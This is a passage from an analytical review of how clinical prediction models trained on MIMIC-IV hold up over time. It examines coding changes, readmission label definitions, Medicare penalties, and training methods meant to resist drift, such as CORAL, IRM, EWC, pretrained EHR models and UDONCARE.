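| | Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The mortality models' performance held steady for a decade, while the length-of-stay models lost about 60% of their advantage over guessing. However, a recurrent network trained on a random sample of patients from all years scored 0.830 on mortality, well above the old network's 0.777 on patients from 2017–2019. Some of that difference must come from the larger training set, since the old network scored only 0.745 on patients from its own years. Some could also come from drift, and the experiment can't separate the two.

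Of these studies, only the one on sepsis directly tested whether ICD codes cause drift. Yang, Karstens and colleagues removed nine inputs that came from diagnosis codes, such as diabetes and heart failure, and retrained the models. On patients from 2017–2019, this raised the recurrent network's AUROC from 0.525, barely better than guessing, to 0.671. When the models were trained on patients from all years, the codes made almost no difference to the recurrent network's AUROC (0.787 with them, 0.783 without) but raised logistic regression's from 0.669 to 0.724.

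The way the researchers defined those inputs probably made the drop in performance worse. They identified diabetes, high blood pressure, heart failure, chronic lung disease and chronic kidney disease only by ICD-10 codes, so these five inputs were "no" for every patient before October 2015, and a model trained on 2008–2010 could learn nothing about them. The recurrent network also rescales its inputs by how much they varied in training. An input that never varied can take an enormous value the first time it is "yes", which may be why this network's performance collapsed while logistic regression's fell much less, though nobody has tested that explanation. Mapping both code versions to the same illnesses might have made the drop far smaller.

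### Why deaths stayed predictable

A patient's death means the same thing in 2008 and 2019, but the sepsis label in these studies can change over time. Researchers infer sepsis partly from orders for cultures (laboratory tests for microbes), so the label can change when doctors order them later or less often.

Yang, Karstens and colleagues found that staff came to take fewer samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, mostly during the day, and that the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. Screening swabs for MRSA, a resistant bacterium, fell by 86% between 2008–2010 and 2017–2019, while blood cultures fell by 16%. Antibiotic use hardly changed. Clinicians suggested to the team, without supporting data, that the hospital's recent mergers and partnerships could have altered its patients and practices.

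Later sampling could also explain part of the sepsis loss that Guo and colleagues measured. They excluded patients who already had sepsis at four hours, and those patients made up a much smaller share of the last year group. If the label simply arrived later, the test set would include, as new cases of sepsis, some patients like those excluded from the training data. Sample timing did change, but its effect on the AUROC is conjecture. To test for an effect, doctors would have to review a sample of charts from each period and judge when the infections began.

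The explanation for long stays is weaker still. Length of stay depends on illness but also on free beds, staffing and discharge habits, and a model that uses only vital signs cannot detect changes in those three. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* offers some support from a comparison between hospitals. Its mortality model, trained on MIMIC, had an AUROC of 0.834 in eICU and 0.868 in a Swiss database, while its predictions of discharge time did not transfer to other databases and worked better when learned locally. But the mortality model scored 0.489 in an Amsterdam database, no better than guessing, and differences between hospitals are only an analogy for changes over time.

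The 2008 change of record system is also evidence against a general rule that mortality models are robust. When Nestor and colleagues predicted long stays, the random forest lost at most 0.10 AUROC on raw item numbers, about a third of its loss when predicting death. With the items grouped by meaning, it lost 0.03, half its loss for death. Mortality scores could fall further because they started higher. The mortality models' stability in MIMIC-IV depended on the record system keeping the same names for its measurements.

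### Why the code-based model lost so much more

The Wild-Time mortality model's score fell from 0.909 to an average of 0.729 on later patients from the same hospital. The training years do not explain the contrast with the other models in this section, whose training data were at least as old. Wild-Time's model was trained on patients up to 2013, Pike's on patients up to 2012, and the models in *AI Gone Astray* on patients up to 2010.

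The inputs are the most likely explanation, because Wild-Time's model used only diagnosis and treatment codes, which changed in October 2015. The sepsis experiment shows that code-based inputs can cause a large loss in performance, but nobody has repeated it for mortality. Codes are not necessarily harmful, though. Guo and colleagues' networks used codes from before the patient entered intensive care along with many other inputs, and their mortality predictions drifted less than their sepsis predictions.

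The models also predict at different times. Those that predict at 4, 24 or 48 hours use the patient's condition early in the stay. Wild-Time's model classifies finished records, so a change in how coders describe a dying patient affects its most useful inputs. Nobody has tested whether this explains the drop.

Finally, most of Wild-Time's admissions never reached intensive care, so a change in which patients the hospital admitted to ordinary wards would affect its score but not the others. To find out how much each difference matters, researchers could train two models on the same intensive-care patients with the same split date, one using codes and the other using measurements from the first 48 hours. Repeating the code-based experiment on all admissions would then show how much of the drop came from the difference in patients.

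## Why readmission within fifteen days is harder to judge

Unlike a record of death in hospital, a readmission label depends on the length of the follow-up period, which hospitals are checked and which kinds of return count. In Wild-Time, accuracy on readmission fell from 73% to 61% on later patients, and training on later years did not restore it. This drop is hard to interpret, both because it is measured in accuracy and because US payment policy changed readmissions during the years the benchmark covers.

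### Fifteen days or thirty

Most American research measures readmission within thirty days, as Medicare does when deciding which hospitals to penalise for excess readmissions. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) follows Medicare's definition and counts an unplanned readmission after 18.0% of 415,231 MIMIC-IV admissions.

Yao and colleagues predict readmission within fifteen days and give no reason for choosing that window. Fifteen days is also the default in the PyHealth library, as it was in the older release 1.1.3, and the library's documentation does not explain it either. The two choices may have a common source, since Yao and colleagues thank Zhenbang Wu, an author of the library, for discussions, but this is weak evidence. The library's developers now seem to prefer the usual thirty days. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026)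 list the MIMIC-IV task with that window in *PyHealth 2.0*, although the online documentation still has a task with the old default. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) still uses language models to estimate the chance of readmission within fifteen days.

One reason to use a shorter window is that a return after five days is more likely to reflect a problem with the stay or the discharge than a return after 28 days. But a shorter window also makes readmission rarer, which makes accuracy a much less informative score.

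### The accuracy of always answering "no"

The Wild-Time paper's description of the dataset does not give the share of admissions followed by a return within fifteen days, but other studies allow an estimate. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) reports a return within thirty days after 20.1% of 422,622 adult admissions, excluding those that ended in death. Dharmarajan and colleagues (2013) found that 61% to 68% of thirty-day returns among older Medicare patients with heart failure, heart attack or pneumonia happened in the first fifteen days. If Beth Israel is similar, 12% to 14% of its admissions are followed by a return within fifteen days, and a program that always answers "no" is right about 87% of the time. Even if every thirty-day return happened in the first fifteen days, that program would be right 80% of the time.

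The benchmark's 73% and 61% are both lower than the estimated score of a rule that ignores the patient, and so is the 66% that the best of the other training methods reached on later patients.

The benchmark's admissions may differ from the hospital's as a whole. PyHealth, for example, drops each patient's last admission, which removes only "no" labels. Applying that rule to the 422,622 admissions above would leave 245,721, with a thirty-day return rate of about 35% and a fifteen-day rate of about 22%. Always answering "no" to the fifteen-day question would then give about 78% accuracy. Based on the description of its tasks, Wild-Time can't have used this rule, because it uses the same records to predict death, and a patient who dies in hospital dies during the last admission. Yao and colleagues may instead have balanced the two outcomes in training, which lowers accuracy by making a model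 answer "yes" too often. Counting the "yes" labels in each year group would settle most of these questions.

Accuracy also moves when the outcome rate moves. If a share π of patients return, a model flags a share *s* of them, and it correctly clears a share *c* of the others, then

accuracy = π × *s* + (1 − π) × *c*.

A model that flags 30% of returning patients and clears 85% of the rest would have an accuracy of 74% if 20% of patients returned, but 68.5% if 30% did, even though its error rates within each group would be the same. Yao and colleagues' reason for scoring mortality by AUROC also applies to readmission, although readmissions are more common than deaths.

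In PyHealth 2.0, Wu and colleagues trained six models to predict readmission on MIMIC-III. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged patients who returned and the share of returning patients whom the model flagged. It is zero if the model flags none of the patients who returned.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConCare | 82.8% | 0 | 0.558 |
| AdaCare | 82.8% | 0 | 0.550 |
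| Recurrent network | 82.6% | 0 | 0.555 |
| RETAIN | 82.4% | 0 | 0.550 |
| Transformer | 81.5% | 0.022 | 0.530 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 80.3% | 0.137 | 0.542 |

Four of the six models did not identify any returning patients. ConCare and AdaCare have the same accuracy, presumably because both predicted that no patient would return, which was wrong for the 17.2% who did. The convolutional network identified the most returning patients but has the lowest accuracy. Wu and colleagues did not tune the default settings, so the models are weaker than they could be. They don't state the readmission window for this table, though the library's default is fifteen days.

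In the same paper, a Transformer has an accuracy of only 73.5% on a readmission task from the eICU database, but its AUROC is 0.815. In PyHealth's eICU task, "readmission" means going back to intensive care during the same hospital stay. The more accurate models can barely rank patients, and they predict a different outcome that is also called readmission. Accuracy also depends on how patients are sampled. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) samples 5,000 readmitted and 5,000 other MIMIC-IV patients, so always answering "no" would be 50% accurate there, and 61% would be a modest success.

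### How well current models predict a return

AUROC does not depend on the return rate in this way, and two recent studies report it for both outcomes. Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026), in *One Loss to Rule Them All*, trained large models to predict when each kind of event would next appear in a patient's record and with what value, then fitted a simple classifier for each outcome. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, rewrote each record as plain text and trained a language model on it. Both studies use a thirty-day window for readmission, so neither result is directly comparable with Wild-Time's.

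| Study and model (AUROC) | Return within 30 days | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues, gradient boosting | 0.726 | 0.882 |
| Jing and colleagues, best model for each outcome | 0.747 | 0.965 |
| Gupta and colleagues, gradient boosting | 0.742 | 0.868 |
| Gupta and colleagues, best model | 0.775 | 0.932 |

Readmission is much harder to predict than death, and better models help less. In the first study, moving from gradient boosting to the best model closes 70% of the gap to a perfect AUROC for death but only 8% for readmission. A likely reason is that readmission depends partly on what happens at home, such as whether the patient can get the prescribed drugs, see a doctor or find help with washing and meals. Hospital records contain little of this information. Timing doesn't explain the difference, because Gupta and colleagues predict death at admission and readmission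 at discharge, when the model has more information about the patient.

A model with a modest AUROC can still give well-calibrated probabilities. Gupta and colleagues' language model had a calibration slope of 1.03 for hospital readmission, and its predicted risks differed from actual rates by about half a percentage point on average. A hospital could use these predictions to plan how many follow-up calls to make, even if many of the calls went to patients who would not have been readmitted anyway.

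Reading descriptions instead of codes helped the language model less in predicting readmission than in predicting death. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the descriptions with code symbols, the AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.766 for readmission and from 0.932 to 0.871 for death. Descriptions might still help the model handle the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, but Gupta and colleagues split their data by patient, not by date, so they did not test the model on later patients.

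### What the label leaves out

MIMIC-IV has no record of care at other hospitals, so a patient readmitted elsewhere is counted as not readmitted. Medicare counts these readmissions because it has the bills from every hospital. The missing records alone can produce drift. Suppose 13% of patients return to some hospital within fifteen days and three-quarters of them go to Beth Israel. The rate in the database is then just under 10%. If a merger or a new ambulance policy raises Beth Israel's share to nine-tenths, the rate in the database climbs to almost 12%, even though 13% of patients still return to some hospital.

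Deaths after discharge are a more serious problem. A patient who dies at home on the third day can't be readmitted, so Wild-Time labels that patient "no", the same as someone who recovered. A model trained on this label can learn to rate patients sent home to die as low risk. Wild-Time's makers could not have corrected this, because MIMIC-IV version 1.0 doesn't record deaths outside the hospital. *Predicting Unplanned Readmissions in the Intensive Care Unit* (2023), which used MIMIC-III, removes everyone who died within thirty days of leaving. That avoids the wrong label, but nobody knows at discharge which patients to remove.

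Some readmissions are planned. A patient on chemotherapy may come in every two weeks for a three-day stay, so each return falls eleven days after the last discharge, within a fifteen-day window. On a three-week cycle the gap is eighteen days, and only a thirty-day window includes it. PyHealth doesn't separate planned returns from emergencies, so under its definition a hospital that moves chemotherapy to its outpatient clinic will seem to have reduced readmissions. *Early Prediction of 30-day ICU Re-admissions* (2019) ignores planned admissions and looks for the next unplanned one. It finds unplanned readmissions for 5.3% of 45,305 MIMIC-III cases, whereas the 2023 study of the same database counts returns to intensive care and gets 11.3%.

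If a patient leaves in the last days of 2019 and returns in January 2020, a database that stops in 2019 has no record of the return. Only about 1.4% of the admissions in 2017–2019 fall in the last fifteen days of that period, so labelling them all as not readmitted has little effect. Researchers couldn't identify and remove those admissions anyway, because every patient's dates are shifted.

PyHealth's rule of dropping each patient's last admission distorts results far more in a study of drift. Suppose that, of 100 patients discharged, 13 return within fifteen days, 30 within two months and 60 within ten years. For discharges in 2009, the rule keeps 60 admissions, of which 22% were followed by a return within fifteen days. For discharges two months before the data end, it keeps only the 30 with a return already on record, and the share rises to 43%. The readmission rate appears to double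 although no patient's risk has changed. Comparisons of year groups that use the PyHealth label are likely to show some of this false trend.

### How payment rules changed the outcome

The Affordable Care Act of March 2010 created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Under the program, Medicare has since October 2012 cut its payments to hospitals whose patients return within thirty days more often than expected, given how ill they were. The cut was capped at 1% in the first year and has been capped at 3% since October 2014. The program first covered patients with heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia.

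This gives hospitals a reason to prevent returns, and also to handle them differently. A doctor can place a returning patient under observation, where the patient gets a hospital bed and treatment but the hospital bills the stay as outpatient care. Medicare's readmission measure excludes these stays. Zuckerman and colleagues followed 3,387 hospitals from 2007 to 2015 in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2016).

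| Within 30 days of discharge | 2007 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, conditions in the program | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Readmission, other conditions | 15.3% | 13.1% |
| Observation stay, conditions in the program | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Observation stay, other conditions | 2.5% | 4.2% |

For the conditions in the program, readmissions fell by 3.7 points and observation stays rose by 2.1. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that hospitals were not substituting one for the other, because hospitals with larger falls in readmission did not have larger rises in observation stays, and observation grew almost as much for conditions that carried no penalty. This is good evidence that deliberate relabelling was not the main cause, but it does not show that patients came back to hospital beds much less often. MIMIC-IV's admissions table includes observation stays, so a label that treats every row as an admission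 includes some returns that Medicare does not count as readmissions.

About four-fifths of Wild-Time's training period came before the first penalties, and all of its test period came after. If readmissions at Beth Israel fell as they did nationally, a model trained on the early years would predict too many of them later, with an observed-to-expected ratio of roughly 0.83 for the conditions in the program. Such a concept shift doesn't explain Wild-Time's drop in accuracy very well, because fewer readmissions should raise the accuracy of any model that mostly predicts no readmission.

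Researchers also disagree about whether the program increased deaths, since hospitals trying to avoid readmissions may have turned away some patients who needed a bed. Wadhera and colleagues (2018) compared deaths within thirty days of discharge across four periods, using about 8 million Medicare hospital stays. For heart failure, the death rate was already rising by 0.27 percentage points between periods before the program, then rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and 0.52 after the penalties began. For pneumonia, the corresponding increases were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed care. Deaths after heart attacks did not follow this pattern, and for all three conditions the penalties were not significantly associated with deaths within 45 days of admission.

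Khera and colleagues (2018) studied the same three conditions from 2006 to 2014 and reached the opposite conclusion. The death rate after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2% for heart failure and from 7.6% to 8.6% for pneumonia, but the increase began before the program and did not speed up when the program started. Over the same years, the death rate in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5% for heart failure and from 5.3% to 4.0% for pneumonia. Some patients who would once have died in hospital may have been discharged home or to a hospice before they died. The drop in hospital deaths is large enough to offset the rise after discharge for pneumonia, but not for heart failure.

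The dispute is about how the death rate would have changed without the program. There is no good comparison group because almost every hospital became subject to it at the same time. The result for deaths counted from admission makes a large harm unlikely, but a small harm for heart failure patients remains possible.

Both teams agree that more heart failure patients died soon after going home. A readmission label counts those deaths as successes, so part of any apparent improvement may come from patients who died before they could return. Researchers using MIMIC-IV version 2.0 or later can avoid this by predicting three outcomes (returned, died without returning, neither) and reporting the rate of each in every year group.

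## Training methods meant to withstand change over time

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all records and ignores their dates. Researchers have proposed many methods that use the dates, hoping that a model trained on old patients will keep working on new ones. On MIMIC-IV, none of the older methods has clearly beaten ordinary training. Papers on newer methods report larger gains, but part of each gain may come from starting with a better model.

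A method can score higher on later patients because it is better in every year or because it loses less over time. If *E* is the score on held-out patients from the training years and *L* the score on later patients, then

gain in *L* = gain in *E* + reduction in the drop (*E* − *L*).

Only the reduction in the drop is robustness, so a study has to report both scores to show it.

### Invariance across periods

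Invariance methods look for patterns that hold in every training period. The methods below all start from *R*ₑ, the model's average error in period *e*.

CORAL (correlation alignment) works on the representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes for each patient just before its prediction. It adds a penalty when the representations differ between periods:

average error + λ × Σ (‖μₐ − μ_b‖² + ‖Cₐ − C_b‖²)

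The sum covers all pairs of periods *a* and *b*, μ is the mean representation in a period, and C is the covariance, which describes how the numbers in the representation vary together. The weight λ sets how much the penalty matters relative to accuracy.

IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for a representation from which the same final prediction rule is best in every period. In the simplified version that Yao and colleagues used for Wild-Time, the training objective is

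Σₑ [*R*ₑ + λ × (slope of *R*ₑ when all log-odds are multiplied by *w*, at *w* = 1)²]

For a yes-or-no outcome, that slope is the average of (predicted risk − outcome) × log-odds. It is zero when scaling the model's log-odds up or down would not reduce the error in that period. IRM therefore penalises models that are overconfident or underconfident in any training period.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error in whichever period is worst:

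θ* = argmin maxₑ *R*ₑ(θ)

Yao and colleagues also tried two methods that blend training records. Mixup averages the inputs and outcomes of two patients, with random weights. LISA, as they used it, blends records only from patients with the same outcome, so that the model relies less on features tied to one period.

CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO need several distinct periods. Yao and colleagues created them by sliding a window of *L* consecutive time steps along the data, which turns *T* time steps into *T* − *L* + 1 overlapping windows, and treating each window as a period. MIMIC-IV has only two year groups before 2014, so windows of one group give two periods, and a window of two groups gives a single period with nothing to compare it to. The published settings list four windows of length three for mortality and three for readmission. Four such windows would fit six single years, but single years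 cannot be identified in MIMIC-IV. However Yao and colleagues built the windows, the methods had at most two separate periods from which to learn what stays constant.

### Continual learning

Continual learning methods train a model on one period after another. The simplest is fine-tuning, in which the model trains on data from 2008–2010 and then continues training on data from 2011–2013.

Fine-tuning can erase what the model learned earlier. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) limits this by making important parameters costly to change:

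error on the new period + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of parameter *i* after training on the old period, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the old predictions depend on that parameter. SI (synaptic intelligence) uses a similar penalty but estimates each parameter's importance during training.

A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) keeps a sample of old records, 1,000 in Wild-Time. Let *g* be the update that would reduce the error on new records and *m* the update that would reduce it on the stored ones. If the two conflict, meaning that *g* · *m* is negative, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

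*g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *m* / *m* · *m*) *m*

EWC, SI and A-GEM protect performance on past patients. Yao and colleagues point out that this is a different goal from doing well on future patients.

### The Wild-Time comparison of 2022

The table shows scores on the benchmark's fixed split, with training data from 2008–2013 and test data from 2014–2019. Mortality scores are AUROC and readmission scores are accuracy, both out of 100, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is ordinary training in which the model's parameters are averaged over the later steps.

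| Method | Death, early | Death, later | Readmission, early | Readmission, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.9 | 72.9 (9.0) | 73.0 | 61.3 (3.5) |
| CORAL | 88.8 | 78.0 (2.6) | 70.2 | 57.3 (4.5) |
| GroupDRO | 89.2 | 76.9 (4.7) | 69.7 | 56.1 (4.4) |
| LISA | 89.3 | 76.3 (8.9) | 70.5 | 56.9 (1.0) |
| IRM | 89.5 | 76.2 (6.3) | 72.3 | 56.5 (3.4) |
| Mixup | 89.8 | 73.7 (7.8) | 70.1 | 58.8 (4.0) |
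| SWA | 89.5 | 69.5 (1.6) | 72.6 | 59.9 (5.5) |
| Fine-tuning | 90.0 | 63.4 (1.9) | 69.7 | 62.2 (3.7) |
| EWC | 89.5 | 62.1 (1.5) | 77.8 | 66.4 (0.1) |
| SI | 89.3 | 61.8 (0.6) | 71.3 | 62.6 (3.3) |
| A-GEM | 88.7 | 61.8 (0.3) | 73.6 | 64.0 (0.1) |

No method came close to its early score on either task. The ranking also reversed between tasks, with CORAL beating EWC by 16 points on mortality but losing to it by 9 on readmission. Both differences are large compared with the variation between runs, so the reversal is probably real.

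The differences from ordinary training are much less certain. CORAL's lead of 5.1 points on mortality has a standard error of about 5.4, because the three runs of ordinary training varied widely. When Yao and colleagues trained on only 30% of the admissions, the lead shrank to half a point. With windows that did not overlap, CORAL scored 71.6, slightly below ordinary training.

CORAL scored 64.8 in the worse of the two later year groups, about the same as ordinary training (65.8). Its average implies a score of about 91 in the better group, which is higher than its own score on early patients. No other method scored above 83 in that group. Either CORAL's performance held up until 2016 and then fell sharply, or one of the published figures is wrong.

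EWC's gain on readmission is easier to interpret because almost all of it was there before any drift. EWC beat ordinary training by 4.8 points on early patients and by 5.1 on later ones. Its scores dropped by 11.4 points over time, compared with 11.7 for ordinary training.

### Scores that look like guesswork

The benchmark's worst scores were on mortality, where all four continual learning methods had an AUROC between 50 (chance) and 53 in their worse later year group. The same models scored about 89 on early patients. Better treatment or a new mix of patients would be unlikely to remove nearly all of a model's ability to tell dying patients from survivors, especially when the model reads codes assigned after the outcome. The drop therefore suggests a problem with the later records.

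The three runs of ordinary training agreed closely on early patients but not in the worse later group, and the cause may have been codes the model was never trained on. Nearly every record from 2017–2019 has ICD-10 codes, while the training records have only ICD-9. If the benchmark's software passed the new codes to the model without translating them, the model's internal values for those codes would still be the random ones it started with, and its predictions would depend on the random seed. Ordinary training still averaged 65.8 in the later group, perhaps because the number of codes in a record partly reflects how ill the patient was.

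The readmission results support the same conclusion. With 30% of the training data, mixup and LISA both scored exactly 30.29% in all three runs for the worse later group. Separately trained models can match this closely on tens of thousands of admissions only if they give practically every patient the same answer. That answer must have been "yes", so about 30% of the patients in that group were readmitted. Always answering "no" would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than any method's score for later patients in the table above.

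In the same experiment, A-GEM scored 80.6% on early patients and 69.9% on later ones, and its three runs differed by about a hundredth of a point on the later patients. It was probably answering "no" almost every time. If so, the share of patients who were readmitted rose from about 19% in the early years to about 30% in the later ones, and a model that always answered "no" would have lost 10.7 points, compared with 11.7 for ordinary training. Most of the drop in readmission scores may therefore come from the change in the readmission rate, because the score depends on that rate. Readmissions were falling nationally, so a rise this large more likely comes from how Yao and colleagues chose the admissions or computed the label.

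This is all inferred from published scores. If it is right, the comparison shows little about how well the methods handle changes in medicine, because a model trained only on ICD-9 records cannot learn what an untranslated ICD-10 code means, whatever the training method.

### Adding recent patients without their outcomes

Guo and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2022 on intensive-care patients, predicting death, long stays, ventilation and sepsis four hours after arrival. They trained the invariance methods on three separate periods from 2008–2016 and tested on 2017–2019. Besides CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO, they tried two more ways to match periods. Maximum mean discrepancy penalises differences between periods in the distribution of the model's predictions. In adversarial learning, a second network is trained to identify a patient's period from the main network's representation, and the main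 network is trained to prevent this.

CORAL, maximum mean discrepancy and adversarial learning can compare periods without outcome data, so Guo and colleagues also gave these methods the records of 100 to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019 with the outcomes left out. A hospital could do the same, since it has its current patients' records before it knows their outcomes.

Guo and colleagues concluded that the methods had not made the models more robust. The AUROC differences from ordinary training ranged from −0.003 to 0.050. Their conclusion makes more sense if positive numbers mean that ordinary training did better, so that the best method gained 0.003. If positive numbers instead mean that the methods did better, the largest gain would about match the largest benefit they found from adding the 2011–2016 patients to the 2008–2010 ones (0.049), which would be hard to call a failure. They also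 report that some methods did significantly better than ordinary training and others significantly worse, all by small amounts.

In one paper's example of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, a model trained the ordinary way on 2008–2016 data misses three of the 11 and raises 29 false alarms. A model trained by adversarial learning with 1,500 recent patients also misses three and raises 28 false alarms.

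The tuning results suggest that the methods helped little. Guo and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ by performance on held-out patients from 2014–2016, and the chosen value was usually so small that it barely affected training. Larger values did not help.

### Why matching distributions cannot repair concept shift

Suppose a hospital starts giving dexamethasone to ventilated COVID-19 patients, and their death rate falls from 41% to 29%, as in the RECOVERY trial. The patients look the same on arrival as before, so their representations match those of earlier patients. The penalty on differences between the two groups' representations is therefore zero, and the model still predicts 41%. New records without outcomes cannot correct it, because they would be identical if the drug had no effect. A method that receives the same data whether or not the drug works produces the same model, which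 must be wrong in one of the two cases.

Matching can also make an accurate model worse. In the invented hospital used earlier, low-risk patients die at a rate of 2% and high-risk patients at 10%, and the high-risk share rises from 20% to 40%. Ordinary training gives the right risk for both groups, so the model correctly predicts 52 deaths per thousand later patients. A matching method instead forces the representations to have the same distribution in both periods. If the risk group is the only input, the method can do this only by giving all patients the same representation, since otherwise the representations would be split 80/20 in the early period and 60/40 in the later one. The model then predicts the early average of 3.6% for everyone, or 36 deaths per thousand when 52 occur, and it can no longer rank patients by risk.

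If a model's representations have the same distribution in two time periods, its predicted risks do too, so the average predicted risk stays the same. This is true however many inputs the model has. If the outcome rate changes between the periods, the average prediction must therefore be wrong in at least one of them. In practice, training methods match the distributions only approximately, which limits both this error and the benefit of matching.

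IRM and GroupDRO use outcomes, but only from the training years. With IRM, a model could learn to ignore an input whose link to death changed between 2010 and 2012, but not one whose link first changes in 2015, after the training years. GroupDRO minimizes the model's loss on the training period where it performs worst, but a new treatment or coding system can make later records unlike those from any training period.

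### Models pretrained on large record collections

A model can also learn the structure of medical records before it learns to predict any particular outcome. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach on electronic health records (EHR) from Stanford's hospitals. The dates in these records are accurate to within 30 days, so the researchers could study individual years.

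The model reads a patient's record day by day and learns to predict the next day's codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. If *r* is its representation of the patient up to today and *v* is the list of numbers that stands for a code, the chance that the code appears on the next day is

1 / (1 + e^(−*v*·*r*))

Pretraining needs no outcome labels, so it can use every patient, up to 1.8 million in this study. The researchers then froze the model and fitted a logistic regression for each outcome on its representations, 800 numbers per patient. For comparison, they fitted logistic regressions on simple indicators of which codes had appeared and when. They trained all outcome models in the main comparison on admissions from 2009–2012.

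| Outcome | Pretrained model, loss of AUROC | Code indicators, loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more (average of later periods) | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Transfer to intensive care (2017–2021) | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission within 30 days (2017–2021) | 7.3% | 4.4% |

For long stays and intensive care, the pretrained model scored higher on the early patients and lost less performance over time. For readmission, it started no better and lost more. For death in hospital, the model trained on code indicators showed no clear loss over the years, so there was little for pretraining to prevent, though the pretrained model still ranked patients better. Guo and colleagues note that pretraining improved overall performance more than robustness. The pretrained model's calibration was sometimes worse, which matters to a hospital that acts on the predicted probabilities.

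The vocabulary's design may account for some of the robustness. The software adds the broader categories above each code, so the record of a patient with wax in both ears also gets the codes for wax in the ear and for ear disorders. Earlier experiments on the 2008 change of record system showed that grouping inputs by meaning can protect a model even without pretraining.

With more pretraining data, their Transformer model also ranked patients better, including those from 2020–2021. But the smallest pretraining collection ended in 2012 and the larger ones extended to 2019, so the extra patients were also more recent.

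Later models in this family are larger. The 2023 study's model has 42 million parameters, while the one in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients, has 141 million. The same paper reports that simple counts of codes remain a strong baseline. The introduction to *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* lists robustness over time among the demonstrated benefits of pretrained record models. This claim fits the Stanford results for long stays better than those for readmission.

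*FoMoH* (2025), a comparison of pretrained models for health records, lists two that were trained on MIMIC-IV, EHRMamba and ETHOS. It reports that their developers tested only how well the models rank patients by risk. To test either model for drift, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining on the early year groups alone. A model pretrained on records from 2017–2019 has already been trained on ICD-10 codes, so its score on those patients would not show how well it handles change.

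### UDONCARE and patients admitted after 2017

Some researchers now train models to be invariant across patient groups rather than calendar periods. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, present UDONCARE, which groups patients by disease. It starts from the ICD-9 hierarchy, in which specific codes sit under broader headings, and sets how much detail to keep in each branch. Heart failure might become one group, while several kinds of rheumatic fever stay separate.

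A small network turns a patient's group memberships into a list of numbers *r* of the same length as the patient's representation *p*. UDONCARE then subtracts the part of *p* that points in the direction of *r*:

*h* = *p* − (*p* · *r* / *r* · *r*) *r*

The model makes its prediction from *h*, which should keep what bears on the outcome in any group.

Hu and colleagues used 49,558 MIMIC-IV patients with at least two visits. They trained on earlier patients and tested on those admitted after 2017, which in MIMIC-IV can only approximate the 2017–2019 year group. They predicted death within a set time after discharge, which differs from Wild-Time's mortality outcome, and readmission within a window such as fifteen days. The table gives AUROC for later patients, averaged over five runs.

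| Model | Death after discharge | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on earlier patients | 59.1 | 60.6 |
| IRM | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Best other method | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| UDONCARE | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary training on later patients | 68.9 | 68.5 |

UDONCARE closed about 80% of the gap between the old model and the up-to-date one. Results varied by less than one point between runs, so that variation doesn't explain the gain. But Hu and colleagues do not report how the methods score on held-out patients from the training years, so we can't tell whether UDONCARE withstands change over time or improves predictions equally in every year. The comparison with the up-to-date model doesn't settle this, because that model uses ordinary training and might also improve with UDONCARE.

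The readmission rate among the test patients also looks unusually high. Hu and colleagues report that the old model's area under the precision-recall curve for readmission was 58%. A model that guesses would score the share of patients readmitted, and the old model's AUROC was only 60.6%, so probably about half of the test patients were readmitted. In the hospital as a whole, roughly one in eight patients returns within fifteen days. The result therefore applies to a selected group of frequent patients. It also depends on how well the researchers translated the later patients' ICD-10 codes, since UDONCARE's hierarchy uses ICD-9 codes.

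*Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) makes a similar comparison on records from OCHIN, a network of American community clinics, training on data from 2012–2021 and testing on later patients. The proposed method raised the F1 score by 16% for predicting diagnoses and 14% for heart failure. These are relative gains on later patients, so they too reflect both robustness to change and general improvement.

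### ADAPT and the worst plausible future

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for both the same year and later years. Its three-step method, ADAPT, assumes that future patients will resemble some mixture of past and present ones.

1. Fit a separate logistic regression for each past year and for the current year. This gives a list of coefficients β⁽¹⁾, β⁽²⁾ and so on for the past and β⁽⁰⁾ for the present.
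2. Form all weighted averages *b* = Σ *w*ₗ β⁽ˡ⁾, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Keep only those that still predict well on held-out patients from the current year. The remaining set C stands for the plausible futures.
3. Choose the model with the smallest error in the worst of these futures:

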